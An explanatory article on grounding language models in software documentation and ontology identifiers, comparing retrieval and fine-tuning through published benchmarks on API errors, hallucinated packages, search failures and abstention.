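# Retrieval versus fine-tuning for grounding language models in software documentation and ontologies

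## Errors about software tools and two ways to reduce them

Grounding a language model means tying its answers to an authoritative source, such as a software manual or an ontology, which is a controlled vocabulary that gives each concept a definition, a fixed identifier and stated relations to other concepts. Language models learn from very large collections of text and code, and store what they learn in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model that relies only on its weights works well for common software, but when the software is rare, new or recently changed, it often writes code that looks right and does not run. Two common remedies are retrieval, which looks up documentation when a question arrives and adds it to the model's input, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further.

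### Five kinds of error

Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 an ordinary programming task. They asked it to use LangChain to write a Python program that answers questions strictly from the content of a PDF file. LangChain is a library, a body of ready-made code that other programs can call on, for applications that use language models. GPT-5.2 wrote about 60 lines that use the right components, but the program cannot run because three of its import statements, the lines that tell Python where to find each component, do not match the current LangChain. One of them looks for `PyPDFLoader`, which reads the PDF, in `langchain.document_loaders`, but it is now in `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

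The component is real and the old address was once correct, so the error here is the use of an interface from another version. A library's interface, or API, is the set of functions and classes through which a program uses a library or service. The same request could have gone wrong in four other ways, and the differences matter because a remedy that prevents one error may have no effect on another.

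GPT-5.2 might have told the user to install an invented package. A package is a downloadable software library, usually from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist. Of 17 models, 16 treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of them, supplied an install command, a usage example, a set of options and a security tip. Another model attributed `@secure-io/sanitize`, which is also fictitious, to Microsoft, which takes away the reader's reason to check. The user supplied the false name in both cases, so the result measures how models handle a false premise. Models also invent package names unprompted, and an attacker can register one and wait for someone to install it.

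A program can also use a real package but call a function that the package does not contain, or one that does a different job. One program in a sample that Majdoub and colleagues examined imports `OpenAIGym` from OpenAI's library, which has never contained anything of that name. Invented functions may be less common than real but wrong ones. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three widely used Python libraries and found that the wrong answers were mostly real functions from the right library, but not the ones the task needed, so checking that a name exists would not catch most of these errors.

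A program can also call the right function with the wrong arguments, either omitting a required value or passing one that the function does not accept. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that knowing which function to call is partly separate from knowing how to call it. The experiment gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, 1,670 tasks that each needed a function it did not know. Supplying the function's name cut selection errors from 83.1% of tasks to 41.9%. Adding a description of the parameters then cut argument errors from 19.4% to 6.6%.

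The last error is a wrong ontology identifier. Suppose the PDF were a hospital letter and the program had to label the patient's symptoms with codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary for the signs of human disease. The code for a seizure is HP:0001250, and the code for ataxia, a disorder of coordination, is HP:0001251. If a model gets the last digit wrong, the program still runs without an error message, but it could record ataxia for a patient who had a seizure.

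Much of the literature calls all of these errors "hallucinations", a term that Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, use for output that is well formed and plausible but incorrect, impossible to run or at odds with the request. They concede that hallucinations are hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. Narrower categories are easier to count. In the sample that produced `OpenAIGym`, 84 of 100 generated programs had at least one import fault. Of the 228 faults, 40.8% were real components imported from the wrong location, 34.6% were missing import lines and 12.3% were components that do not exist. Majdoub and colleagues chose LangChain and similar frameworks for the sample because these frameworks change so fast, so the 84% figure should not be applied to older, more stable libraries.

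### Why models make these errors

A language model's training stops at a cutoff date, so its weights cannot include later changes to a software library. GPT-5.2's reported cutoff, for example, is August 2025. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how models keep generating outdated calls after an interface changes, without indicating that the calls may be wrong.

Models also make more errors with functions that are rare in public code, even when the software is years older than the cutoff. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, counted how often functions of the Amazon and Microsoft cloud services occur in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, and then asked models to call those functions. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote a valid call in 93.66%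 of tasks when the function occurred more than 100 times in the collection, but in only 38.58% when it occurred ten times or fewer.

Ontology identifiers are an extreme case of the same problem, because a term appears in text far more often than its identifier. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, searched PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and found that an HPO term occurs there 30,903 times on average and its identifier 1.1 times. A model's training data can therefore contain a great deal about a symptom but almost never its identifier. About 40% of HPO terms have never been used to annotate a disease, and the two models in the study, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, gave the right identifier for only 0.3% of those terms.

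The remaining cause is that training data mixes versions. PyTorch, a machine learning library, has had three names for its least-squares function. Its developers replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in August 2019 and then with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021, but the programs written in the meantime stayed online. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched public code for 145 such pairs of old and new names from eight Python libraries. They found 19,103 pieces of code with the new name and 9,022 with the old one. A model trained on such code learns from both, and as Cipollone and colleagues point out, training compresses everything into a single set of weights with no explicit mechanism for keeping the versions apart.

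Cipollone and colleagues found that between 33% and 71% of a library's functions were added, removed or changed across 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Working without tools, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on these functions than on those that had stayed the same. The losses grow toward the newest releases, but closeness to the training cutoff does not explain them, so a later cutoff is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. There is also often no warning, because an outdated function may still run in the user's version, and nothing prompts a model to look anything up if it does not detect a gap in its knowledge.

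### What documentation and ontologies contain

Both remedies use software documentation. Its core is the signature, which gives a function's name, its parameters and their default values. Jain and colleagues reproduce a condensed version of a typical entry, for a Microsoft cloud storage function called `delete_blobs`. It lists one required argument, `blobs` (the stored files to delete), and several optional ones, including `delete_snapshots` and `if_modified_since`. The signature usually comes with a description of what the function does and returns, and often with a few lines of example code.

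Developers publish change notes with each release to record what they have added, changed or removed, such as the replacement of `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Command-line programs also include help text that lists the available options when the user types something like `--help`. Because this text ships with the program, it normally matches the installed version, whereas a web page may not.

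Official documentation can be incomplete. Cipollone and colleagues found that `torch.Size`, which was part of PyTorch's public API from the earliest releases, did not appear in the documentation until version 2.4, in July 2024.

An ontology entry is more regular. HP:0001250 has the name "Seizure" and a definition. The definition, reproduced in TIB's *C0036572 HPO*, a record at a German technical library, describes a passing abnormality of the nervous system with signs or symptoms that come from excessive or synchronous activity of neurons in the brain. The entry also has a place in a hierarchy, between broader concepts and narrower ones that have their own identifiers. A table from Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, lists seizures in general under 0001250, absence seizures under 0002121, febrile seizures under 0002373 and atonic seizures under 0010819. A different vocabulary will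 give the same concept a different code. In MeSH, the subject headings of the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), it is D012640, according to NLM's *Seizures* (2026), which also lists alternative names such as "Convulsion".

The digits of an HPO code can't be worked out from the term it identifies, as with 0001250 for seizure. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) calls such identifiers arbitrary, and the ontology's makers intend them to be. Gene symbols are easier to guess. TP53 stands for "tumor protein p53", so a reader who knows the protein's name could come close to the symbol. Most function names can be guessed in the same way, and a programmer who has never seen `delete_blobs` might well type it. For a model to give the right HPO code, the term and code must have appeared together in its training data or be in its context when it answers.

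### Retrieval and low-rank fine-tuning

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) takes the second approach. It keeps a searchable collection of documentation, the index, outside the model. When a question arrives, a search picks out the passages that seem most relevant, and a program adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. For the request about PDF files, the search would ideally return the LangChain page with the current import line, and the model would only have to copy it. When LangChain changes again, someone replaces the page in the index, and the model's weights stay the same. RAG can still fail if the index lacks the page, if the search returns a different one, or if the model writes the outdated import line even with the right page in its prompt.

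Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data, such as questions about a library together with correct answers. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, called an adapter. Pericharla and colleagues applied LoRA to identifiers. They took 200 pairs of term and code from an ontology, phrased the question about each pair in five ways, and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting 1,000 prompts. Such training aims to make the answers part of the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights without reference material in the prompt.

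Retrieval and fine-tuning differ mainly in where the model gets facts when it answers. Retrieval puts them in the prompt, where a user can read them, compare them with the answer and trace them to a page. Fine-tuning stores them in the model's weights, where nobody can look them up, and correcting them means training again. However, a fine-tuned model needs no search and no room in the prompt for retrieved text. It may also learn general patterns, such as how a certain kind of program usually fits together. The two methods can be combined, since a model with a fine-tuned adapter can also read retrieved pages.

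### How researchers measure reliability

For whole programs, the usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's single answer passes the tests. Its meaning depends on what the tests check. Liu and colleagues require the code to run without error, call the function in question, and reproduce the calls of a reference solution. Jain and colleagues count a call as valid if its arguments fit the signature, without running the program, so they would accept a call that deletes the wrong file.

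Code that calls the right function can still fail to run. Ashik and colleagues gave 11 models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, short descriptions of recent changes in Python libraries and asked for example code. On average, 74.64% of the examples incorporated the change, but only 42.55% of those ran.

The package hallucination rate is the share of recommended package names that do not exist in the programming language's registry or standard library. A name should count as existing only if it existed on the day the model answered, since somebody may register it later. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) therefore compares the date of each answer with the date the package first appeared. In Python, a package and the module inside it can have different names, so a correct import line may look like it contains a made-up package name.

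Identifier accuracy, the simplest of the three measures, is the share of terms for which the model's first answer is exactly the right identifier. A near miss, such as HP:0001251 for a seizure, counts as wrong. GPT-4o scored 8.8% on the 18,988 HPO terms that Hier and colleagues tested.

An assistant can do better on one of these measures and worse on the other. Suppose assistants A and B receive the same 100 programming requests. A answers all of them and names one package in each answer. Five of the packages do not exist, and 80 of the programs pass their tests. B declines 40 requests and names one package in each of its 60 answers. One of the packages does not exist, and 48 of the programs pass. B's package hallucination rate is lower than A's (1.7% against 5%), but so is its pass@1 (48% against 80%). Someone comparing only hallucination rates would choose B, even though it solves far fewer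 problems.

Refusals distort real measurements in the same way. Churilov tested five models from 2025 and 2026 and calculated the rate of invented packages both per package mentioned and per answer. GPT-5.4-mini, which he ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, had the highest rate per package mentioned, at 5.02%. It also had the lowest rate per answer, at 2.15%, mainly because it declined, or returned no usable code, for 31.51% of the prompts.

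## How retrieval puts documentation in front of the model

Before anyone asks a question, the builders of a retrieval system split the documentation into passages and store them in an index. The needed information can get lost at this stage, or later in the search, the ranking or the prompt.

### From a documentation page to an answer

The function `kaiser_sinc_filter1d` builds a filter that removes high frequencies from a sound recording. It is part of diffusers, a Python library for models that generate images, audio and video. Liu and colleagues reproduce an entry for the function with three parameters (`cutoff`, `half_width` and `kernel_size`), three short usage examples, 330 words on how the filter works and 21 lines of source code. They also reproduce a task that needs the function. The task description specifies a low-pass audio filter with a cutoff of 0.25, a half-width of 0.05 and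 a length of 101 samples, but does not name the function.

The builders of a retrieval system first split the documentation into chunks, passages short enough to search and fit into a prompt. Liu and colleagues cut each entry into 512-word windows and start a new one every 448 words, so neighbouring chunks share 64 words. A 600-word entry becomes two chunks, words 1 to 512 and words 449 to 600. The overlap helps keep sentences at a boundary intact, but the second chunk may still contain the end of the source code without the list of parameters. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by keeping everything about one operation in a single chunk, so each parameter's description stays with the operation it belongs to.

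The search compares a query with every chunk. In the filter example, the query is the task description plus the programmer's existing code, which sets the variables `cutoff`, `half_width` and `kernel_size`. The classic method is keyword search, usually with the BM25 scoring formula, which gives a chunk points for each word it shares with the query. Rare words add more points than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a length correction keeps long chunks from ranking higher just because they contain more words. The word "kernel" probably occurs in many diffusers entries but `half_width` in very few, so a match on `half_width` would move the right entry towards the top.

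Embedding search tries to match meaning instead of exact words. A separate model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the query, and the search then computes the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

q is the query's embedding and d is the chunk's. q · d is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the vectors' lengths. The formula gives 1 when both vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the query were (0.6, 0.8). A chunk at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 and a chunk at (1, 0) would score 0.6. All three vectors have length 1, so the denominator is 1. Liu and colleagues also scale their embeddings to length 1,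 so their search only needs to compute q · d. Their embedding model reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so a longer chunk's score depends only on its beginning. This affected 81% of the chunks when the index held complete entries.

Keyword search does surprisingly well on code, at least when the query shares exact words with the documentation. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared BM25, a keyword search method, with two embedding models on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. They measured recall, the share of questions for which at least one of the top five results was about the right item. When the documentation included example code, BM25's recall was 72% to 94%, and the better embedding model's was 21% to 72%. However, the tasks came from those examples, so queries and pages shared many exact words. On 133 functions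 where the page showed a different example, BM25 was only about as good as the better embedding model. When the team phrased the requests for one library, Polars, in plain English, BM25's recall was 31%.

Letting the model write the query can narrow this gap. Jain and colleagues have the model draft a call without documentation, then search for functions whose names resemble the one in the draft. If the model invents the name `remove_blobs`, the search could still find the page for `delete_blobs`.

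The search then sorts the chunks by score and keeps the top few, often five. Some systems add a second model, a reranker, that rereads and reorders the top candidates, although Maninger and colleagues found that a reranker did not improve their results. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the prompt starts with the heading "Reference Documentation", followed by the five chunks in order of rank, the existing code, and the task description. It ends with an instruction to write only the missing lines.

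The model then generates its answer one token at a time, as it would with any other prompt. If the entry for the filter is among the five chunks, the model can copy the function's name and match its parameters to the variables in the existing code. Most of the other chunks will be distractors, passages that are not about the item needed, and the prompt does not label them as such.

### Which parts of the documentation help

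A failure in this pipeline can come from the search or from the documentation itself. To study the documentation alone, Liu and colleagues skipped the search and put the correct entry, called oracle documentation, straight into the prompt.

Their benchmark, NovelAPIBench, consists of functions that a particular model cannot yet use. The team took 21 Python libraries and compared the last release before December 2023 with a recent one, which gave them 2,600 functions, classes and methods that were new or had a changed signature. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then helped to assemble an entry for each one and wrote programming tasks around it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tried every task three times without documentation, and the team dropped a task if any attempt succeeded. They also dropped tasks that GPT-5-mini could not solve with the complete entry. This left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions. The selection means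 that the benchmark cannot show how often models fail in everyday use, but it can show what helps them when they do. The pass@1 results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were:

| Documentation in the prompt | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Function name only | 20.4% |
| Signature, with parameter descriptions | 43.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Prose explanation | 3.2% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% |
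| Everything | 71.4% |

Examples help most because they show both which function to call and how to call it. The 3.2% result for prose alone understates how useful prose is, because the prose-only prompt leaves out the fields for the function's name and parameters, and only 14% of the answers called the right function. Adding prose to the signature is a fairer test, and it raised the result from 43.0% to 46.9%. The difference between signature plus examples and the complete entry is not statistically significant, so a much shorter prompt could work nearly as well.

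Even the complete entry left more than a quarter of the tasks unsolved. Pass@1 was 86.0% for easy tasks, most of which need little more than a direct call, but 44.4% for hard ones, in which the call is part of a longer program. Larger models do better. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on its own set of 1,569 tasks, reached 84.8% with the complete entry, 80.0% with examples and 59.3% with the signature.

Signatures matter more when an existing function has changed. For the 688 new functions, adding the signature to the examples made almost no difference (68.5% against 69.1%). For the 168 changed functions, it raised pass@1 from 61.2% to 71.4%. One of these, `get_2d_sincos_pos_embed_from_grid`, used to take only `embed_dim` and `grid`, but now also accepts `output_type`, which sets whether the result is a NumPy array (the default) or a PyTorch tensor. An example that omits `output_type` is still correct,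 but it looks like the old usage, so it doesn't show a model how to get a PyTorch tensor. The signature lists every parameter, including `output_type`.

Examples may have led partly because GPT-5-mini was given the same examples when it wrote the tasks. In 85.3% of tasks, the reference solution used the same set of named arguments as one of the examples. Liu and colleagues therefore generated new examples that had not been used to build the benchmark, and repeated the test on 1,617 tasks. Pass@1 with examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0%, still far above the signature (44.5%) and the source code (50.3%). For changed functions, however, the new examples scored 8 points below the signature, and adding the signature to them raised the score by 15 points. If a prompt has room for only one of the two, the signature is the safer choice for a changed function.

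A single example can also mislead. For the 133 functions mentioned above, from the machine learning library Ivy, Chen and colleagues supplied the correct page with an example that did not match the task. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 66.2% of the tasks with the whole page and 78.2% after the team deleted the example. In one case the page's only example used the padding setting "VALID" while the task required "SAME", and even Qwen2.5-Coder-32B copied "VALID". It got the task right after the team added four more examples, two with each setting. A model trained to reason at length before answering did slightly better with the mismatched example, solving two more tasks than without it.

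Jain and colleagues found a different ranking in 2024. They gave StarCoder2-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, documentation from the right page for each task in their own benchmark, CloudAPIBench. A prose description raised the share of valid calls from 41.8% to 53.2%, and a list of required and optional arguments raised it to 86.8%. The full page reached 88.8% but took up 685 tokens on average, against 53 for the list. Much of the disagreement with NovelAPIBench probably comes from the scoring. CloudAPIBench accepts any call whose arguments fit the signature, so a prompt with the signature contains nearly everything the test checks.

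### When retrieved documentation does harm

CloudAPIBench is old by the standards of the field, but it is a clear demonstration that retrieval can make a model worse. It has 622 short Python tasks, each of which needs one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. Jain and colleagues built a retriever whose accuracy they could set, and for the main test they made it return one page per task, the right one half of the time. The table gives GPT-4o's share of valid calls, where "rare" functions occur at most ten times in The Stack v2 and "common" ones more than 100 times:

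| Use of documentation | Rare functions | Common functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 38.58% | 93.66% | 66.40% |
| Always | 47.94% | 54.63% | 51.45% |
| Only when the model seems unsure | 55.43% | 94.15% | 74.60% |

Retrieval helped with the rare functions but lowered GPT-4o's performance on the common ones by 39 points. GPT-4o could already call most of the common functions correctly, and pages about other functions led it to make mistakes. The retriever in this test was right only half the time, so the 39-point drop is not an estimate for a well-built system. However, StarCoder2-3B, a smaller model, needed a retriever that was right more than 80% of the time just to match its unaided performance on common functions.

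The last row of the table shows selective retrieval, which uses the model's draft to decide whether to search. One check looks up the drafted function name in the index and triggers a search if the name is missing. This catches invented functions but not real functions that do the wrong job, which Cipollone and colleagues found to be the more common error in the Python libraries they tested. With StarCoder2-3B, the lookup alone reversed the drop in valid calls that retrieval had caused for common functions, but it lost some of retrieval's gain for rare ones, where valid calls fell from 46.1% to 36.0%.

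The other check measures the model's confidence in a function's name by the lowest probability it assigned to any token in that name. Suppose a model splits `delete_blobs` into `delete`, with a probability of 0.95, and `_blobs`, with a probability of 0.60. Its confidence in the name is 0.60, which is below the threshold of 0.8 that Jain and colleagues set, so this draft would trigger a search. They use the minimum rather than the average because one wrong token makes the whole name wrong.

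With both checks in place, GPT-4o consulted the documentation for 3.4% of the tasks with common functions and 50.6% of those with rare ones. It also did better on the rare functions than when it always retrieved, presumably because wrong pages no longer spoiled the calls it could make unaided. However, the model may have to write its answer twice, and the confidence check works only where the developer can see token probabilities. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026), a later system for deep learning programs, uses a related idea. It first works out which functions a task is likely to need, then handles these candidates differently depending on whether they exist.

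Newer models still benefit from documentation when the software changes fast. Majdoub and colleagues tested this on 300 tasks with LangChain and four similar frameworks. One component of their system lists the libraries a task needs, finds their official documentation on the web, and extracts import lines and short examples. A second writes the program, and a third checks it against the documentation and sends back corrections. With this system, GPT-5's library errors fell from 168 to 104. Imports of things that do not exist fell from 28 to 11, but imports from the wrong location, the fault in the PDF program, fell only from 35 to 31.

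These gains come from the whole system, so the team also tested it with DeepSeek-V3, removing one part at a time. The full system left 114 errors, compared with 196 when the model worked alone. Removing retrieval raised the count to 177 and removing the checking component raised it to 149, so retrieval contributed more than any other part. The share of files counted as correct improved less, from 71% to 83% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 81% to 85% for GPT-5. A file could count as correct even if no one had run its program logic.

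### Web services and constrained decoding

A program uses a web service by sending a request to an endpoint rather than calling a named function. An endpoint is a web address combined with a method such as GET (to read data) or POST (to send data), and the request can carry parameters in several places. Many services describe their endpoints and parameters in a machine-readable format called OpenAPI. Maninger and colleagues built an index from such descriptions, with one chunk per endpoint, and tested 24 open models on 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The right endpoint was among the top five search results in 95.2% of the tasks.

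When the models had to choose the endpoint themselves, retrieval cut the number of nonexistent endpoints by 82% on average. The share of fully correct requests rose from 13% to 22%, excluding models that produced no runnable code. In a second version of the test, the prompt contained the right endpoint and the models only had to fill in the parameters. Retrieval cut requests with invented parameters by 60%, but the share of correct requests stayed at about 26%.

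With retrieval, the models invented fewer parameters, but most of them added more real ones that the task did not call for. Asana, for example, has an optional debugging parameter called `opt_pretty` that makes replies easier for people to read. Every Asana endpoint accepts it, so it appeared in every chunk that the search returned, and many models added it to their requests. Maninger and colleagues suspect that models treat retrieved text as a hint to use as much of it as possible.

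They also tried constrained decoding, which acts on the model's output instead of its prompt. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A checker sets the probability to zero for any token that would break a set of rules, and the model picks from the rest. Maninger and colleagues wrote a program that derives the rules from a service's OpenAPI description. Once the model has written `axios.post(`, the start of a POST request in JavaScript, it can continue only with an address that accepts POST. The address determines which parameter names the model can write, and each name determines what type of value can follow. The rules also prevent the model from using a parameter twice or closing the list before it has supplied every required parameter.

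A model under these rules cannot produce an endpoint or parameter that is missing from the description, and such inventions fell to zero. Every open model that the team could test this way also produced more correct requests on the 395 tasks. The average share of correct requests rose to 28% when the model chose the endpoint and 57% when the prompt supplied it. On 28 tasks taken from real programs, however, 6 of 23 models got worse when they had to choose the endpoint.

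The checker used for constrained decoding slowed generation from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, although it was a prototype and faster engines exist. More of the code also failed to run, possibly because the rules pushed models away from the wording they would otherwise have produced. The method requires control over each token choice, so the team could not apply it to GPT-4o.

Combining constrained decoding with retrieval gave the best individual scores. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, for example, reached 67% on the tasks where it had to choose the endpoint. But when the prompt already supplied the endpoint, average correctness was 14% lower with both methods than with constrained decoding alone. The decoding rules allow every parameter in the description, so they don't stop a model from copying `opt_pretty`.

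## What happens when the index lacks the needed page

Retrieval can fail in four ways, and each needs a different repair. Suppose a programmer needs `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`, the audio filter from diffusers. If the index dates from a release before the function existed, it has no entry for the function, and no search method can fix this coverage gap. If the entry is in the index but ranks sixth, a prompt with room for five chunks will not include it. The search may also return only one chunk of a longer entry. Or it may return the whole entry with four others about similar filters, and the model may call one of those filters instead.

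Some pages repeatedly rank too low in search results. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) calls these blind spots and shows that a small program can predict them from a page's embedding. Adding text to the affected pages before indexing them improved the search results. In other cases, the model never searches for the page. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) studied questions that require several facts, and had the system keep a list of the parts it had not yet answered. On one set of questions, this cut the cases with missing evidence from 382 to 234 with the same search method and collection. However, the model also treated more parts of the question as answered too early and gave up more often.

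### Search compared with the correct page

Liu and colleagues repeated their NovelAPIBench tests with retrieved documentation instead of oracle documentation to measure how much performance drops when the model relies on search. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B received the top five chunks from an index of 130 to 668 entries, depending on the field. The index contained every function the tasks needed, but pass@1 with complete entries still fell from 71.4% to 51.0%.

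Recall was 77.4%. The table separates these hits from the misses:

| Search result | Tasks | Pass@1 with search | Pass@1 with oracle documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 1,292 | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| Miss | 378 | 1.9% | 60.1% |
| All | 1,670 | 51.0% | 71.4% |

Misses account for about 13 of the 20 points lost, and hits account for the other 7. The 1.9% is low partly because Liu and colleagues had already dropped every task the model could solve without documentation. The missed tasks were also harder, since the model solved fewer of them even with the right entry in the prompt.

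The loss on hits could come from incomplete entries or from distractors. To compare fairly, Liu and colleagues looked at the 960 tasks where the search found the right function with all four kinds of documentation. Search still lowered scores by 6.4 points with complete entries, 6.6 with signatures and examples, and 3.9 with signatures alone, but it did not lower them with signatures and prose explanations. A signature usually fits into a single chunk, so distractors probably caused most of the loss with signatures alone, and the prose may have helped the model tell similar functions apart. The experiment does not separate the two causes directly.

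Chen and colleagues give an example of a distractor misleading a model. A task for the data analysis library Polars needed `starts_with`, and the search returned the pages for both `starts_with` and `ends_with`. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used `ends_with`, but got the task right when the prompt contained only the `starts_with` page.

### Estimating the effect of a coverage gap

These results make it possible to estimate what would happen if some pages were missing from the index:

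accuracy = c·r·h + (1 − c·r)·m

Here c is coverage, the share of questions whose page is in the index, and r is recall when the page is there. The product c·r is the share of questions for which the model receives at least part of the right page. The model's accuracy is h on those questions and m on the rest.

With complete coverage, the NovelAPIBench figures give 1 × 0.774 × 0.653 + (1 − 0.774) × 0.019 = 0.510, or 51%, which matches the measured result. If the index covered only 80% of the questions, c·r would be 0.8 × 0.774 = 0.619, and accuracy would fall to 0.619 × 0.653 + 0.381 × 0.019 = 0.411, or about 41%. Each point of coverage adds roughly half a point of accuracy in this setting.

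The estimate depends above all on the assumption that pages are missing at random. Missing pages often cover new features, which people are also likely to ask about. Suppose an index contains 95% of a library's pages but predates the latest release, and half of this month's questions concern that release. Then c is 0.5 rather than 0.95, and the formula gives 26%.

The formula also assumes that r, h and m stay the same as pages disappear. Recall might rise slightly in a smaller index, because fewer pages compete for the top five places. The value of m depends heavily on the library. It is close to zero in NovelAPIBench by design, but a model that already knows a library well can often answer without the page, and a missing page then does much less harm. Finally, the formula assumes that each question needs one page. If a question needs two, and gaps are independent, an index with 80% of the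 pages contains both only 64% of the time.

### Pages with missing or incorrect parts

An index can have a page for every function and still lack information, because the pages may be incomplete or wrong. Chen and colleagues tested this by damaging documentation. Their four less common libraries, Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy, each appear in fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub, while Pandas, a data analysis library, appears in more than five million.

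For each function, the team took an example from the documentation and removed the line that calls the function. The model had to restore the line from the surrounding code and the expected output, and passed if its code produced that output. When a BM25 search retrieved five pages from the undamaged documentation, the average pass rate of four models on Ibis rose from 19% to 57%. It reached 74% when the prompt contained only the right page.

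The team then deleted or corrupted one part of the pages at a time. The table gives the relative change in pass rate across the four libraries, from the least affected model to the most affected:

| Change to the documentation | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|
| Delete the examples | −58% to −75% |
| Delete the description | +3% to −10% |
| Delete the parameter list | +3% to 0% |
| Add a false prefix to the function's name in the text | −3% to −8% |
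| Add a false prefix to the name in the example | −5% to −37% |
| Replace the name with a synonym in the text | −7% to −14% |
| Replace the name with a synonym in the example | −3% to −13% |
| Add a parameter that does not exist | −2% to −6% |
| Rename the parameters in the text | −5% to −14% |

Most of this damage had little effect on the models as long as a correct example remained. But when the sample code contained a wrong name, such as `ivy.func_add` instead of `ivy.add`, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B both lost 37% across the four libraries, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost only 5%.

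Deleting the examples lowered pass rates so much mainly because none of the three search methods then found the right page for more than 33% of the tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's pass rate fell from 66–82%, depending on the library, to 22–39%. When the team gave the model the right page directly, deleting the example lowered the range only from 79–90% to 56–84%.

These figures overstate the value of examples, because the team built the tasks from those same examples. The plain-English requests for Polars avoid part of this problem. Deleting the examples barely changed recall on those requests (from 31% to 33%), but the average pass rate still fell from 43% to 28%, so the examples helped the models write the call even though they did not help the search find the page.

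Incomplete pages also matter less when a model already knows the library. On Pandas, the four models passed 56% of the tasks without any documentation, and deleting the examples reduced their pass rate with search by a relative 36% to 51%. A company that tests its retrieval system on a popular library could therefore underestimate how much incomplete pages will hurt performance on its internal library.

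### When models answer without enough information

A page can be about the right function and still not contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if a reader could draw a plausible answer to the question from it. A page that names `delete_blobs` but omits its parameters is relevant to a question about deleting a file's snapshots, but not sufficient. A system can apply this definition while it is running because it doesn't need to know the correct answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human raters on whether the text was sufficient in 93% of 115 test cases.

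Ideally, a model would answer when the retrieved text suffices or when it reliably knows the answer already, and otherwise abstain by saying it does not have the information. Joren and colleagues found that models often gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining. They tested leading models of 2024 on general knowledge questions, and retrieval made all three proprietary models abstain less. The share of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the retrieved text answered many of the questions. But the models also answered many questions for which the text was insufficient.

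Refusing every time the text is insufficient would sacrifice correct answers. The best models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, usually because they knew the answer or could fill in a missing step. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's own estimate of its confidence, which increased accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer by 2% to 10%.

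Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested a situation much closer to outdated software documentation. They built an index from the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025, then asked 27 models 300 questions about features that the wiki documented only later. Another 700 questions had answers in the index. The results, averaged over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, were:

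| Retrieval | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further rounds of search | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval made models more cautious in DeclineCraft, which seems to contradict what Joren and colleagues found. This is partly because DeclineCraft measures abstention only on questions that the index cannot answer, while the earlier percentages cover all questions. Additional searches, however, barely improved accuracy and made models less likely to abstain. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching again, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

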